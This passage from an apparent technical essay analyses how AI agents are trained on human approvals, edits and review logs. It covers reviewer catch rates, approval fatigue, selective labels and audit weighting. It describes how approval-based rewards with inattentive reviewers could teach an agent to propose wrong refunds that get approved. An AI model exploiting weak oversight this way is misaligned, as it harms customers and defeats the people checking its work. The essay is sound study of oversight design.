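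Reviewers did better in two smaller experiments. In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who reviewed each action separately blocked about 60% of these 7. Others set rules in advance, which cut their prompts from 18 to about 11, but they blocked only about 40%, so fewer prompts did not make them more careful. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers who saw a bare prompt blocked 45% of unsafe actions.

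Bad actions were common in both experiments (7 of 18 actions in one and 6 of 12 in the other), whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one in a session. People may look harder when they keep finding problems. If so, a shop where 2% of refunds are wrong should expect a catch rate closer to Anthropic's, although its reviewers know refunds better than the testers knew their borrowed code.

### What an approval is worth at the shop

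Let $w$ be the share of proposals that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch, and $f$ the share of correct proposals that they deny by mistake. The chance that an approved proposal is wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{w(1-c)}{w(1-c) + (1-w)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose reviewers at the larger shop see all 10,000 refunds, 200 of which are wrong, and never deny a correct one. If they catch 13.6% of the wrong ones, they deny 27 refunds and approve 9,973. About 173 of those approvals (1.7%) are wrong, compared with 2% of all refunds before review.

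| Catch rate | Wrong refunds denied | Refunds approved | Wrong refunds approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 9,990 | 190 | 1.9% |
| 13.6% | 27 | 9,973 | 173 | 1.7% |
| 45% | 90 | 9,910 | 110 | 1.1% |
| 80% | 160 | 9,840 | 40 | 0.4% |

At the lowest catch rates, an approved refund is hardly more likely to be right than an unreviewed one. When 98.3% of the labels are correct, nearly all of that accuracy comes from the agent, which was right 98% of the time before review. When reviewers catch 80% of errors, the error rate among approvals falls to a fifth of what it was, so the approvals add real information.

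Mistaken denials add wrong labels to the log. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers who caught 45% of unsafe actions also denied 8.3% of harmless ones. At those rates, the shop's reviewers would deny 90 wrong refunds and 817 correct ones, so nine out of ten denials would be mistakes. When the agent rarely errs, even a low rate of mistaken denials can make most denials wrong.

SFT on approvals has a further limitation when the current model wrote the log. Let $d(y)$ be the chance that a reviewer denies output $y$. The probabilities of all outputs always add up to one, so the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the model's own outputs is zero. It follows that

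$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(1-d(y))\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[d(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

On average, the first SFT step on approved proposals has the same direction as a step that makes denied proposals less likely, so the approvals add no direction of their own. If reviewers approve everything, the average first step is zero, and the model changes only because some refunds happened to appear in the log more often than expected from their probability.

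For the lamp order, the policy gives the 500-dollar refund a probability of 0.30. If reviewers catch that refund 13.6% of the time and approve everything else, a model that copies the approved proposals perfectly will still propose it with a probability of 0.27. If they catch it 80% of the time, the probability falls to 0.08.

When an older model wrote the log, SFT makes the learner more like that older model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had given to real users. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 81.9 to 73.2. Nobody had filtered those answers for quality, and inattentive reviewers don't filter a log much more.

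KTO has the opposite problem, because it can give a few denials too much influence. With 9,973 approvals and 27 denials, the balance that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend would give each denial 246 to 369 times the weight of an approval. One mistaken denial would offset hundreds of correct approvals.

### Approvals that nobody gave

People approve actions for reasons other than agreement. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, concludes that repeated approvals "may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure, not preference". Reviewers also sometimes approve an action without being able to see what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and attributed 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect. For example, approving a routine-looking request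 to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains.

In 80 of the 290 reports, including some of those 31, the user had set the agent to run without asking. If the software logs such actions as "approved", the training data will contain approvals that no person gave. This could affect many logs, since Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A log should record whether a person or a standing rule allowed each action.

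### What people keep

Whether people keep or discard the agent's work after the decision may be better evidence than the decision itself. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool and published their code. The researchers replayed every change an agent made, marked the lines it had written, and checked which of them appeared in the developer's next commit, a saved version of the project.

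In the September 2026 version of the dataset, 59.4% of the agents' code survived into commits. Developers deleted most of the rest. When the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, 92 of the deleted pieces did not reappear in any form, so a deletion usually means the developer didn't use the code. The code wasn't necessarily bad, because the developer may have changed plans.

Whether code survives is also an ambiguous signal of its quality. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% where the agent and the developer both contributed. The agent may have written better code in those sessions, or the developer may have checked it less. Commits from the first group introduced 0.47 likely security flaws per 1,000 lines, versus 0.15 in the second, so the code that survived more often was not safer. However, developers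 using Claude Code objected to its work after about 46% of prompts in both groups, so those who left the writing to the agent were still paying some attention.

Survival rates can also change for reasons unrelated to quality. The rate in SWE-chat rose from 44.3% in the April version, but between April and September the number of projects also grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Better agents, different users or different projects could each explain part of the increase.

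For a refund, the equivalent of surviving code is a payment that nobody reverses or complains about. This signal is also biased, because customers complain about underpayments and rarely about overpayments. Suppose 100 of the 173 wrong refunds that reviewers approved were too large and 73 were too small. If 60% of the underpaid customers complain and the shop removes their cases from the training data, 100 overpayments and 29 underpayments remain. The data now contains fewer errors, but a larger share of them train the agent to pay too much.

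### Rejections that leave no trace

The tool behind SWE-chat saves a session only when the developer commits something, so the dataset omits sessions where the developer gave up on the agent's work entirely. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues estimate that the true average would be 58.6 if developers abandoned 20% of all sessions and each of those deserved a zero.

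The shop can lose rejections in the same way. A reviewer who sees the 500-dollar proposal may refund 50 dollars by hand in the payment system because that is quicker than editing the proposal. The proposal then expires, and the log shows a timeout or nothing at all. The shop can recover these cases by matching expired proposals with manual refunds on the same order. Each match supplies the rejected amount and the correct one, just as an edit would.

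A later approval can also hide an earlier refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent then continued by another route, and the person could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. If the refund agent proposes 500 dollars, then 450, then 400, a tired reviewer may approve the third attempt. The log should link all three attempts to the same case so a developer can see that the 400-dollar approval followed two denials.

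### Training on acceptances

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains one of its models directly on whether users accept its output. The model, Cursor Tab, predicts a programmer's next change. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described the training in 2025. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

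$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should show a suggestion only when users would accept it more than 25% of the time.

This form of reinforcement learning needs data from the model it is updating. Before each training step, Cursor therefore releases the latest version to users and collects their reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accept about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the model has mainly learned when not to make one.

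Accepting a code suggestion is better evidence of what a person prefers than approving an agent's action. A programmer can ignore a suggestion and continue typing, but an agent waiting for permission does nothing until someone answers, and approving is the quickest way to let it continue.

Cursor's reward would therefore work badly at a shop with inattentive reviewers. Suppose the refund agent gets 0.75 for an approval, −0.25 for a denial, and 0 for passing a case to a person. If reviewers catch 13.6% of wrong refunds, a wrong refund has an 86.4% chance of approval and an expected reward of 0.61. Training would teach the agent to propose clearly wrong refunds instead of passing the case on. With rewards of 0.10 and −0.90, proposing a refund is better than passing the case on only if the chance of approval is above 90%, and the same refund's expected reward falls to about −0.04. If reviewers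 caught 80% of wrong refunds, Cursor's original numbers would be enough to discourage them.

An acceptance rate can also rise because the suggestions have become easier to accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that maximising the acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and keep. Its newer model raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. But an early version, trained with reinforcement learning, made its suggestions longer by adding too many comments, so GitHub had to penalise the unnecessary ones.

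Counting what users keep helps because they often accept a large block of code and then fix the part that is wrong (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*). The paper's method trains a model on code that people wrote, not on acceptances, and ends each training example where the next stretch of code becomes hard to predict, so that the assistant leaves the real decisions to the programmer. In a study, 18 participants accepted this assistant's suggestions 31% more often than a baseline's and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. Because deletions fell while acceptances rose, the higher acceptance rate probably reflects better suggestions.

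### Learning from what users write next

Users also react in words. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of the messages retried an earlier request with added feedback, 40.4% made a new request, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. A learner therefore cannot treat the absence of praise as a complaint. A new request is not a reliable sign of approval either, because the user may have given up on the earlier one.

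The praise that does occur is unreliable. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that users sometimes praise a model for complying with a harmful request. The researchers also trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on reactions from WildChat. One version used KTO and only whether each reaction was positive or negative. Two others used SFT on new answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints. GPT-4o-mini saw the complaints when writing answers for one of these versions but not for the other. The table gives the scores on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests.

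| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on good and bad reactions | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| SFT, new answers written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| SFT, new answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Much of the gain from SFT has nothing to do with feedback, because GPT-4o-mini is stronger than either student. The last two rows show the effect of the complaint alone, which helped on short questions and hurt on detailed requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess what users left unsaid may make a model follow clear instructions less closely.

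Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the problem lies in the scoring. They had models revise flawed answers from real conversations with and without the user's feedback. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without it, and a small model in 53% with feedback and 26% without it. They then had another language model choose between the two revisions in the cases that only the revision with feedback had fixed. It preferred the fixed answer in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Since a language model also scored the answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment, that experiment may understate the value of feedback.

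The disagreement remains unresolved because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revised answers rather than models trained on them. Their automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the problem also agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations. Both groups found feedback that a general model should not learn from. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that only 47.9% of the feedback applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a preference that others may not share.

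Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid sorting messages into good and bad. Their method compares the probability of each token in the original answer before and after the model sees the user's next message, $o$:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, o, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

Training makes a token more likely if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the agent proposes 500 dollars and a reviewer replies, "Only the lamp was broken." If the probability of the token "500" falls from 0.30 to 0.03 once the model has read that reply, $A_t$ is about −2.3. The researchers found values close to zero for messages on unrelated subjects, so a change of subject teaches the model little.

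The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from a WildChat subset that other researchers had selected because users gave feedback in them. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly chosen conversations raised the win rate to 50.7% but lowered the score on difficult technical questions from 14.0 to 13.4. Jin and colleagues also found filtering essential. When they paired original answers with rewrites based on users' comments, they discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original.

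The shop should also use the method on reviewers' comments and leave out replies from people who gain from the agent's mistakes. A customer who receives a 500-dollar refund for a 50-dollar lamp may write "Perfect, thank you!", and the method would probably make such refunds more likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish honest feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

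Agents can also learn from other reactions to their actions. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains agents while people use them, drawing on tool results and screen changes as well as users' replies. Training during use is still unusual for coding agents. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), their developers mostly extract feedback from old logs for a later round of training.

### Giving approvals the right weight

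A developer can discount careless approvals without discarding every approval, and reading time is the easiest clue to collect. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a bare prompt, 38.6 seconds with a full log of events and 33.2 seconds with the screen organised around consequences. People using the organised screen decided faster than those reading the log and were at least as accurate, so a longer time does not always mean a better decision. Very short times are easier to interpret. At 240 words a minute, a 100-word refund proposal takes 25 seconds to read, so a reviewer who approves it after three seconds has not read it.

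The shop can measure reviewers' care directly by planting errors. It adds proposals it knows are wrong to the queue, makes sure the software cannot pay them, and counts how many each reviewer denies. If a reviewer catches 32 of 40, the estimated catch rate is 80%, give or take 12 percentage points. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, including small ones such as forgotten postage, because a reviewer who spots an absurd refund may miss an 8-dollar mistake. They should also be rare. A reviewer who sees 2,000 refunds a month already sees about 40 wrong ones, so planting 40 more in one month would roughly double the error rate and might make the reviewer more alert than usual. Spreading them over several months reduces this effect.

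The catch rate then determines how much weight to give an approval. An approval multiplies the odds that a refund is right by $(1-f)/(1-c)$, where $c$ is the catch rate and $f$ is the share of correct refunds that reviewers deny. If reviewers never deny correct refunds, that factor is 1.16 for a catch rate of 13.6% and 5 for a catch rate of 80%. The logarithms of these factors, 0.15 and 1.61, measure the strength of the evidence, so an approval from the more careful reviewer should get about 11 times the weight. Even good approvals may need less weight than corrections, as they did for one of Zeng and colleagues' student models.

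An automatic check can find many of the wrong approvals that remain. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers approved 910 dangerous commands, and the automatic check blocked 800 of them. A shop could compare each approved refund with the price of the damaged item and have a second reviewer look at any mismatch before adding the refund to the training set.

Later outcomes can reveal other mistakes, as long as the shop looks for errors in both directions. Complaints reveal refunds that were too small. To find refunds that were too large, the shop could ask for photographs or compare the refund with what the customer sent back. Until it does, it should not count an approved refund as correct just because the customer is happy.

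## Selection bias when only flagged actions are reviewed

Reviewers can judge only the refunds that reach their queue. At the larger shop, the flagging filter sends them 500 of the month's 10,000 proposals and lets the other 9,500 through. To separate the filter's effect from that of careless approvals, suppose for now that reviewers correctly judge every refund they see. They approve 380 proposals and edit or deny 120.

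| Proposal | Number | Reviewer's judgement | Outcome of the proposed refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and approved | 380 | In the log | In the log |
| Flagged, then edited or denied | 120 | In the log | Does not exist |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | Missing | In the log |

Only the 380 approved refunds have both a judgement and an outcome. The shop never finds out how a denied refund would have turned out. It sees what happened after the 9,500 unflagged refunds, but that is weak evidence because customers rarely complain about being paid too much.

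### The same gap in courts, banks and hospitals

A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), named this problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to automate its decisions. If the model rejected a loan that a loan officer had approved, the company could check whether the borrower had repaid, but it had no repayment record for loans the model approved and the officer had refused.

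The shop's log is one-sided in the same way. If the filter flags refunds above 200 dollars, the shop can tell from the log which errors it would miss by raising the threshold to 300, but not how many more it would catch by lowering the threshold to 150.

Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. Doctors usually follow up a screening test with a biopsy only if the result is abnormal, so they find few of the cancers the test misses. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. The test is abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal results, 40 have a biopsy anyway, which finds cancer in 5.

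Among patients who had a biopsy, the test caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only 40 of the 400 patients with normal results had a biopsy, so the 5 cancers found among those 40 suggest about 50 in the whole group. By the same reasoning, the 100 patients with abnormal results have about 67 cancers. The test therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. The same correction raises the share of healthy patients with a normal result from 58% to 91%. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, describes both errors as the usual result of leaving out unverified patients.

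The shop's filter catches 120 of 200 wrong refunds, or 60%. On the log alone it appears to catch 100%, which makes it look even better than the screening test, because every wrong refund that reviewers found was one the filter had flagged.

### What flagged refunds teach a model

Let $Y=1$ if a refund is wrong, let $X$ be its recorded features, and let $R=1$ if someone reviews it. The shop wants to know $P(Y=1 \mid X)$. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on reviewed cases learns $P(Y=1 \mid X, R=1)$ instead. If the filter uses only features in $X$, the two probabilities are equal for any kind of refund that reviewers sometimes see. For the kinds they never see, the model has to extrapolate.

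Most obviously, a model trained only on the flagged refunds can get the error rate wrong. Of the 500 flagged refunds, 24% are wrong. Of the 9,500 others, 80 are wrong, or 0.84%, and those errors are unlabeled. Suppose the shop trains a model on the flagged set to predict errors, and has the agent ask a person whenever the predicted chance of an error is above 10%. The agent may then ask about almost every 20-dollar refund, because the model has seen no small refunds and couldn't learn that they are usually right.

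Training on flagged cases can also teach the agent the wrong correction. Suppose 100 of the 120 flagged errors are overpayments and 20 are underpayments. Among the 80 unflagged errors, 20 are overpayments and 60 are underpayments, mostly because the agent forgot the postage. The edits in the log then lower the refund five times as often as they raise it. An agent trained on them may learn to propose less in general, which would make underpayment, the most common error among small refunds, worse. A language model is flexible enough to learn that the correction applies only to large refunds, but the log has no examples showing where the correction stops applying.

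Some faults rarely appear among the reviewed actions. A filter that checks only the amount will flag a refund to the wrong account only if the refund is large. If the filter flags 5% of refunds, and 10 refunds a month go to the wrong account regardless of size, it flags one misdirected refund every two months on average.

If the shop filled the gap by labelling every unflagged refund as correct, 99.2% of those labels would be right, but all 80 hidden errors would be used as correct examples in SFT.

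De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest a more careful version, which they tried on data from a child-maltreatment hotline. If staff decided not to investigate a call, the county did not learn whether the child was later placed outside the home. The researchers trained a model to predict the staff's decisions. Where the predicted chance of an investigation was below 5%, they treated the staff's "no" as the outcome. On the real data this made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because staff seldom dismissed calls that consistently. On partly simulated data it corrected a model that did badly on calls that staff consistently dismissed.

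The method assumes that experts who always agree are right. A rule that sends only refunds above 200 dollars for review also treats smaller refunds consistently, but no expert has looked at those, so the consistency is not evidence that they are correct.

### Retraining the filter on its own cases

Retraining a filter every month on the errors reviewers found can fail to improve it. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* for a bank that uses a fixed cut-off to choose borrowers and then trains a new rule on the results. If the old rule always refused some group that was worth lending to, a new rule can get the best possible score on the data and still refuse that group.

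The proof relies on the fact that a new rule's score on old data is unaffected by how it treats cases the old rule excluded. Suppose the shop compares two new filters. Both flag every refund above 200 dollars, and one also flags small refunds with missing postage. They score the same on the log because it has no labels for small refunds. More months of data collected the same way would still give them equal scores.

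Retraining can narrow what reviewers see. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who visits one of two districts each day. The chance of visiting a district equals its share of the crimes recorded so far, and the officer records only crimes found on these visits. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, all visits eventually go to the second district. If the rates are equal, the split of visits settles at a random value that depends on the initial records, so the system never detects that the districts are alike.

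Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the record regardless of where the officer goes. Suppose residents report crimes in proportion to the true rates. By the researchers' formula, the 10% district then gets 46% of visits if reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, close to its fair share of 48%. It gets 38% if reported crimes have only a tenth of the weight of discovered ones. Customer complaints could similarly weaken the loop for refunds, but they would draw reviewers towards underpayments.

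Adding randomness to the choice of cases is a more dependable remedy. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) compares two ways for an insurer to choose claims to investigate. Always choosing the claims that looked most fraudulent could leave the insurer with a wrong model, no matter how many it investigated. Choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted chance of fraud, appeared to lead to the right model. The evidence comes from simulations in which the insurer's model had the correct general form.

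Revelas and colleagues also proved that an insurer who chooses which claims to investigate using only past data can update its model by the ordinary formula, as if the claims had arrived at random. But repeatedly investigating nearly identical claims reveals little about the others.

### Weighting each case by its review probability

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, notes that importance sampling can correct the policing loop. The idea is to count each observation more heavily the less likely it was to be made. For a review log, this means weighting each reviewed case by one over its review probability, a method that statisticians call inverse-probability weighting. The estimated number of wrong refunds is

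$$\hat{E} = \sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}} \frac{e_i}{p_i},$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if refund $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $p_i$ is the chance that it was reviewed. A wrong refund with a 2% chance of review appears in the sum 2% of the time and counts 50 times when it does. On average it therefore adds exactly 1.

Suppose the shop adds a random audit that picks each unflagged refund with a probability of 2%. The audit covers 190 refunds in an average month. Flagged refunds have a review probability of 1, so the 120 errors among them count once each. The audit finds 1.6 errors on average, and each one counts 50 times, which gives the correct total of 80. But the estimate varies a lot from month to month. Its standard deviation is

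$$50 \times \sqrt{80 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 63.$$

| Errors the audit finds | Chance | Estimated unflagged errors | Estimated share of all errors that the filter catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 32% | 50 | 71% |
| 2 | 26% | 100 | 55% |
| 3 | 14% | 150 | 44% |
| 4 or more | 8% | 200 or more | 38% or less |

In one month out of five, the audit finds nothing, so the filter looks perfect. Cronin and Vickers show the same instability in their screening example. The 40 biopsies of patients with normal results found five cancers, which gave a corrected catch rate of 57%. If they had found one cancer, the rate would have been 87%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%.

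They also simulated 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had their results verified, and scored the test on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The corrected score averaged 0.758, close to the true 0.750. But in 95% of the simulated studies the score fell between 0.577 and 0.860, compared with 0.728 to 0.774 when every patient was verified. Standard 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time, so the shop should not rely on standard margins of error when its audit finds only one or two errors.

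If the agent and the filter stay the same for a year, the standard deviation of the monthly average falls to about 18. A 10% audit reduces the standard deviation to 27 in a single month, but requires 950 extra reviews.

The weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. If auditors wrongly reject 1% of correct refunds, they add about 94 false errors to the estimate, more than the 80 real ones. A second person should check every error the audit finds, which takes little time when there are few.

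Other organisations already combine targeted and random checks. According to *FAA Framework* (2025), card-fraud systems routinely send some random transactions to manual review, whatever their risk score. The US tax service audits some taxpayers because they look likely to owe money, and a random sample to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), which used the service's audit data, found that choosing only the most promising audits substantially biased estimates for the whole population. A method that combined both aims collected more revenue and kept the estimate accurate.

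### Using the weights in training

The same weights can go into a training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}} \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss for one record, such as the SFT loss, and $N$ is the number of proposals, reviewed or not. On average, this equals the loss the shop would get by reviewing all 10,000 refunds. The 190 audited refunds now carry 95% of the weight, matching the share of proposals they represent.

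These weights make the results noisier. The 690 reviewed refunds give a result about as stable as 210 equally weighted ones would, and a single audited error can affect the model as much as 50 flagged ones. The shop could cap the weights at 10, which makes training steadier but counts small refunds at only a fifth of their proper weight. Estimates of the error rate need the full weights, but a cap is often a reasonable compromise for training, because a flexible model can learn different behaviour for large and small refunds as long as it has examples of both.

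### Spending the audit where errors are likely

A stratified audit divides the unflagged refunds into groups and samples each at its own known rate. Suppose 1,000 of them were nearly flagged and contain 50 errors, while the other 8,500 contain 30. The shop can split its 190 reviews between the two groups in several ways.

| Review rate | Reviews of the riskier 1,000 | Reviews of the other 8,500 | Errors found on average | Standard deviation of the estimate |
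|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same in both groups | 20 | 170 | 1.6 | 63 |
| In proportion to the square root of the expected error rate | 58 | 132 | 3.4 | 52 |
| In proportion to the expected error rate | 119 | 71 | 6.2 | 63 |

The square-root rule gives the most precise estimate, about as good as that of a simple audit with 270 reviews. Sampling in direct proportion to the expected error rate finds almost four times as many errors as the simple audit, but it estimates the total number of errors no more precisely, because each rare error found in the safer group gets a weight of about 120. The proportional rule suits a shop that mainly wants corrections to train on. If the shop guesses the error rates badly, the estimate is less precise but still right on average.

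Predictions can reduce the noise further. Suppose an automatic check gives each unflagged refund a predicted chance $m(x_i)$ of being wrong. A doubly robust estimate adds up these predictions and uses the audit to correct them:

$$\hat{E}_{\text{DR}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m(x_i) + \sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}} \frac{e_i - m(x_i)}{p_i}.$$

The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the review probabilities are correct. Say the check compares each refund with the item's price and marks 60 of the 9,500 as wrong. Of those, 50 are real errors, and the check misses 30 others. The audit then only has to estimate the effect of the check's 40 mistakes (10 false alarms and 30 missed errors), and the standard deviation falls from 63 to 44. Even a poor check cannot bias the result, because the shop sets the audit rate itself and so knows the review probabilities.

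Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, combine inverse-probability weights with machine-learning predictions to compare the accuracy and fairness of algorithms. They need two assumptions to get a single answer. Every kind of case must have at least some minimum chance of being observed, and among cases with the same recorded features, that chance must be unrelated to the outcome. Without these assumptions, they can give only a range.

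A random audit meets both conditions by design. A review of cases that a supervisor picks on a hunch does not, because the hunch may come from a phone call that isn't recorded in the log. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that judges and borrowers also act on private information, and that ignoring this makes both predictions and evaluations misleading. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that methods for filling in missing labels all depend on assumptions that nobody can verify, so even sophisticated statistics cannot replace the audit.

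### Refunds with no chance of review

A refund with zero probability of review never enters the weighted sum, so weighting can't account for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues give a legal example from New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. If no judge releases these defendants, data on other defendants can't show how people arrested for murder would behave if released.

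Before the shop introduced its audit, the 9,500 unflagged refunds had no chance of being reviewed. Reviewers found 120 errors among the flagged refunds, but the unflagged ones could have contained anywhere from 0 to 9,500 more, so the overall error rate could have been anywhere from 1.2% to 96.2%. The upper figure is implausible, but the reasons for rejecting it come from outside the reviews. Weighting cannot correct last year's log, but the shop could still review a random sample of that year's unflagged refunds if it kept the customer's message and the order for each.

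Some actions may still have no chance of review if they bypass the audit. For example, software might pay refunds to long-standing customers under an "always allow" rule before the audit selects actions to review. If there are 1,000 such refunds, they could contain anywhere from 0 to 1,000 errors, and auditing more of the other actions would not narrow that range. A company can also create this gap later by discarding some records, such as failed tool calls, before training.

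Varying the threshold at random is an easy way to give some actions a chance of review when they would otherwise have none. If the filter flags refunds above 150 dollars for a random half of refunds and above 250 dollars for the other half, any refund between those amounts has a 50% chance of review and gets a weight of 2. Refunds below 150 dollars still need an audit.

### Differences between reviewers

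Reviewers disagree, and comparing their decisions can tell us something about the refunds that one of them denied. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assignment of cases to decision-makers as a natural experiment. For example, a defendant whom a strict judge keeps in jail might have gone free under a lenient one. If cases reach judges more or less at random, the lenient judge's records show how some of the defendants the strict judge detained would have behaved if released.

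Suppose the shop assigns flagged refunds at random to two reviewers and later checks every refund they approved. Out of every 100 refunds, the strict reviewer approves 60, of which 2 are wrong, and the lenient one approves 90, of which 6 are wrong. The strict reviewer's figures alone imply that between 2 and 42 of every 100 refunds were wrong, depending on how many of the 40 he denied were wrong. The lenient reviewer's figures give a range of 6 to 16. Because both saw the same mix of refunds, the true rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 6% and 16%.

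A single figure requires a further assumption. The lenient reviewer approved 30 more refunds than the strict one and let through 4 more errors, so about 13% of the extra refunds were wrong:

$$\frac{6-2}{90-60} \approx 13\%.$$

This is the error rate for all proposals only if the extra refunds were typical. They probably were not, since they are the borderline cases on which the two reviewers disagree. Chen and colleagues show that the formula holds if, for example, the log records everything that helps to predict an error, but they consider such conditions too strong for many real applications.

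Even the range is valid only if cases are assigned to reviewers almost at random, given the features in the log, and every kind of case has some chance of approval. Reviewers must also affect the recorded outcome only by approving or denying. For example, if the shop counts errors by complaints and one reviewer also phones customers to apologise, that reviewer's refunds will look better than they are.

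Chen and colleagues tested their methods on 10,459 home-loan applications with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers who relied partly on hidden information, then concealed the outcomes of the loans these officers refused. Inverse-probability weighting did about as well as no correction, because it could adjust only for recorded features. The methods based on differences between officers did better as the hidden information became more important. The version that used ranges even beat the one that calculated exact rates when the extra assumption was true, perhaps because the ratio in the exact formula is hard to estimate.

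For the shop, this method helps with refunds that one reviewer would deny and another would approve, but it provides no information about the 9,500 refunds that neither reviewer sees.

### When users decide what to review

A shop controls its own filter, but in many products each user decides how much to review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

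Anthropic thinks this is because new users check each action beforehand, whereas experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more human input, according to Anthropic, and the change may partly reflect people adjusting their settings, since the product starts everyone on manual approval.

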